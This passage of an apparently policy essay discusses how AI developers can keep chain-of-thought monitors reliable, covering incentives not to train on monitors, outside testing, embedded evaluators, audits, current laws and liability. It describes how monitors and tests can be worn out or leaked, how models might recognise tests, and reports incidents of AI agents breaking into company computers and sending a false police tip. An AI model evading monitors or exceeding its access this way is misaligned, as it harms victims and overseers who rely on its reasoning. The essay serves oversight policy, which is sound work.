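The developer gains 5 units by training on the tool, whatever its rival does. If both train on it, each ends up 4 units worse off than if both had held back, and the rest of the world bears 36 units of harm. If training couldn't win customers from its rival, the developer would lose 3 units by training and would hold back voluntarily.

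A promise between the two would not change this, because each would still gain 5 by breaking it. They need an expected penalty larger than 5, so if an auditor detects half of all violations, the penalty for each detected violation has to be more than 10.

Whether real developers face this situation depends on how much they gain by training on their measurement tools. The gain from training on the chain of thought may be small at present, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated such training as a mistake. Keeping the reasoning away from graders also takes little work, if Redwood Research's estimates are roughly right. Restraint is a bigger sacrifice if a developer also has to give up a faster design whose reasoning nobody can read, or use a smaller model that reasons at greater length.

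### Targets, and patients who go without

International agreements on antibiotics have set targets but few penalties. The 2024 UN declaration that set the 70 per cent target for Access drugs is a political commitment, and a country that misses the target faces no sanction. The declaration also aims to cut deaths associated with resistance by 10 per cent from their 2019 level by 2030.

The 70 per cent target is a share, so a country can reach it without protecting any drug. If doctors prescribe 60 Access courses for every 40 of other antibiotics, they could reach the target by switching ten of the 40 to Access drugs, which would reduce selection for resistance to the other antibiotics. They could also keep all 40 and add 34 Access courses, many of them unnecessary. Total use and resistance therefore need tracking as well.

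There is little sign yet that resistance is declining. The UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) reports that English surveillance data show the problem still getting worse. These data cover one country only a year after the declaration, so they don't show that the target has failed.

Many patients can't get an antibiotic they need. In 2025 GARDP researchers estimated that eight low- and middle-income countries had about 1.5 million infections with carbapenem-resistant Gram-negative bacteria in 2019 but bought enough suitable treatment for about 7 per cent of them. Rules that restrict these drugs don't help patients whose hospitals never stock them. A subscription in a rich country helps these patients only if the company also supplies poorer countries at a price they can afford.

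Holding alignment tools in reserve can leave people out in a similar way. If a few large companies keep the best tests secret, small developers can't use them to check their models, and academics can't find out whether the tests work. An outside body could run the tests for anyone who asked, though each additional user would increase the chance of a leak.

### Who could check

Developers could agree on common rules through an industry body, if competition law allowed it. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, explains the value of a readable chain of thought in its *Issue Brief* (2026). Many people at developers, outside evaluators and AISI signed the paper by Korbak and colleagues, so the idea has support across the field. Checking compliance would be harder, because outsiders can't reliably tell from a model whether it was trained on a tool.

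| Arrangement | What it can verify | Access it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal rule | What each grader received | Staff already have it | Managers overrule it, and nobody outside finds out |
| Outside body holds the test | Behaviour in scenarios the developer has not seen | Use of the model, preferably on computers the developer can't log | Scenarios leak, or the model recognises them as a test |
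| Embedded evaluators | Training practices while training is under way | Training records, grader inputs and staff | The company limits what they see or publish |
| Periodic audit | Whether past training followed a written rule | Complete records, with samples the auditor chooses | The rule is vague, or the auditor wants to keep the client |
| Law | Whatever regulators have the power to inspect | Documents, and employees who can report safely | Nobody detects the violation, or the law does not cover it |

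An outside body that holds a test needs a way to run it on the developer's model. If it sends the scenarios to the developer's servers, the developer could record them. If the developer hands over the model's weights, it risks having its most valuable property stolen. A third option is to run the test on a secure computer that neither side controls alone and that releases only the agreed result.

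The test body can also look for leaks by randomly dividing its scenarios into an exposed half, which it runs on the developer's servers for every release, and a protected half, which it runs only on a secure computer. If the model fails 10 per cent of the protected scenarios but only 5 per cent of the exposed ones, the exposed half has probably leaked. The body needs about 430 independent scenarios in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. The method would not detect training on tasks that resemble both halves equally.

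Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but spend time inside the company, where they can examine internal records. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by agreeing to let Apollo Research inspect its records of interventions in training. An embedded evaluator could see whether a grader received the chain of thought, which no test of the finished model can establish.

Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's accidental grading shows why such access matters. Its reviewer thought the most important missing fact was the scale of the reinforcement learning, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. An embedded evaluator could see that number in confidence and publish only a judgement on whether it supports the company's conclusion. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, who therefore needs to be free to say that the company refused a request or that the evidence was too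 weak.

An auditor visits less often and compares the company's records with a written standard. The records have to be complete, because a company that chooses which training runs to show can leave out the ones with problems. A clean audit also becomes outdated once a team changes a grader. Financial auditors have a well-known conflict of interest because the companies they examine pay them. For AI, a regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor and paying the auditor from a levy on developers.

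None of these arrangements is enough if the rule covers only training signals. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, focuses on new model designs that might reason without producing readable text. A company could adopt such a design and still comply with a ban on grading the chain of thought.

Redwood Research has therefore proposed that companies regularly publish information about their models' architecture, with outside verification. One measure it recommends is opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest sequence of computation a model can carry out without passing through readable text. Measuring it requires design details that companies usually keep secret, but not access to every training record.

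Outside checks may become more important as AI systems do more of the development work. Redwood Research expects that these systems will mainly try to do well on whatever training might check, and could easily miss a grader that reads the wrong material. An internal rule that relies on a programmer noticing such a mistake would then give less protection.

### What current laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of leading models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover, among other things, the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, but the act doesn't prohibit training on a monitor.

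A developer can therefore make its own promise enforceable by putting it in its framework. If the framework says no grader will see the chain of thought, the developer violates the law by breaking that promise or by making a materially false statement about complying with it. If the framework doesn't mention graders, the law doesn't clearly require the developer to disclose what graders see. A developer can also drop the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

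The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and much less for the biggest companies. If training on a tool brought a competitive advantage, bad publicity would probably deter a developer more than the fine.

The law also requires developers to report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. A developer that has made its monitors unreliable by using them in training may not notice these incidents, and so may not report them.

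New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act requires more detail about training. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of their training methods and main design choices, including what they designed the model to optimise for, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. A regulator could use this to ask whether a monitor's score was part of the reward. The public might not see the answer, and the Act does not prohibit using the score this way.

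These laws make a false promise riskier, but they leave developers to decide whether to promise anything about held-back tools. A narrow addition would require developers to disclose which monitors, probes and evaluations have contributed to training. Evaluators would then know which tools' clean results to distrust, and regulators would not have to decide in advance when training with these tools is acceptable.

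### Accountability when nobody can read the reasoning

The strongest legal argument for a duty to keep models monitorable concerns what happens after something goes wrong. In *Suspicious Minds*, published on the legal site Lawfare in November 2026, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argued that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers should not make models more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise. They begin with that summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents worked together for days to break into computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department.

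After an incident like these, investigators want to know whether an agent followed a bad instruction, misunderstood its limits or knowingly exceeded them. The agent's actions can look the same in all three cases, but its reasoning may distinguish them. A developer whose training makes that reasoning uninformative damages evidence that victims, courts and other developers may need. This weakens the argument that a developer who wears out a tool mainly harms itself.

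One objection is that courts can manage without knowing what an AI system intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, point out that liability often depends on a person's intention, and that today's AI agents don't have intentions as humans do. They propose objective standards instead, so a court could ask whether the company took reasonable care without having to interpret the agent's reasoning.

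A company might still claim that it could not have foreseen what an opaque system would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility. Strict liability would avoid the question, because the company would pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* cites a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to apply strict liability to the development of leading AI models, as the law already does to keeping wild animals.

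These rules would reduce the need to read a model's reasoning in court, but somebody still has to notice the harm and trace it to a particular system. The Tech Policy Press article notes that a company harmed by an AI system may settle privately, so outsiders never learn what happened. In a study of how agency law applies to AI agents, Kolt (2026) also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Liability also comes too late for harm that compensation cannot repair.

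*Law-Following AI*, an earlier article by O'Keefe, Winter and others, takes a more direct approach. It argues that the law should place duties on AI agents themselves and require developers to design agents that rigorously obey those duties. Developers would need a way to check that an agent obeys the law when it thinks nobody is watching, so this proposal also depends on tools that still work.

A duty to keep a model's reasoning readable could also give its developer a reason to train the model to write reasoning that looks innocent, since prosecutors could use that reasoning against the developer. When a company destroys documents, a judge may let the jury assume that they were unfavourable to the company. Lawmakers could adopt a similar rule for AI, under which a developer that had trained on its monitors, or kept no record of whether it had, could not use their clean readings in its defence.
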